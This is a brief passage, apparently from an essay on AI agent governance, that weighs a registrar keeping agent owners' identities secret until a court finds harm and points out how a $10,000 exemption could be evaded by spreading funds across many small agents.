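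One compromise is for a registrar to keep owners' names secret and reveal one only after a court finds that the owner's agent did harm. The registrar's power would carry the same risks as an upgrade key, and several people could share it in the same way. The rule could also exempt agents that control, say, $10,000 or less, such as a $50 hobby agent. But one person could then run 1,000 agents with $9,999 each, and nobody could discover this without checking who owned the small ones too.
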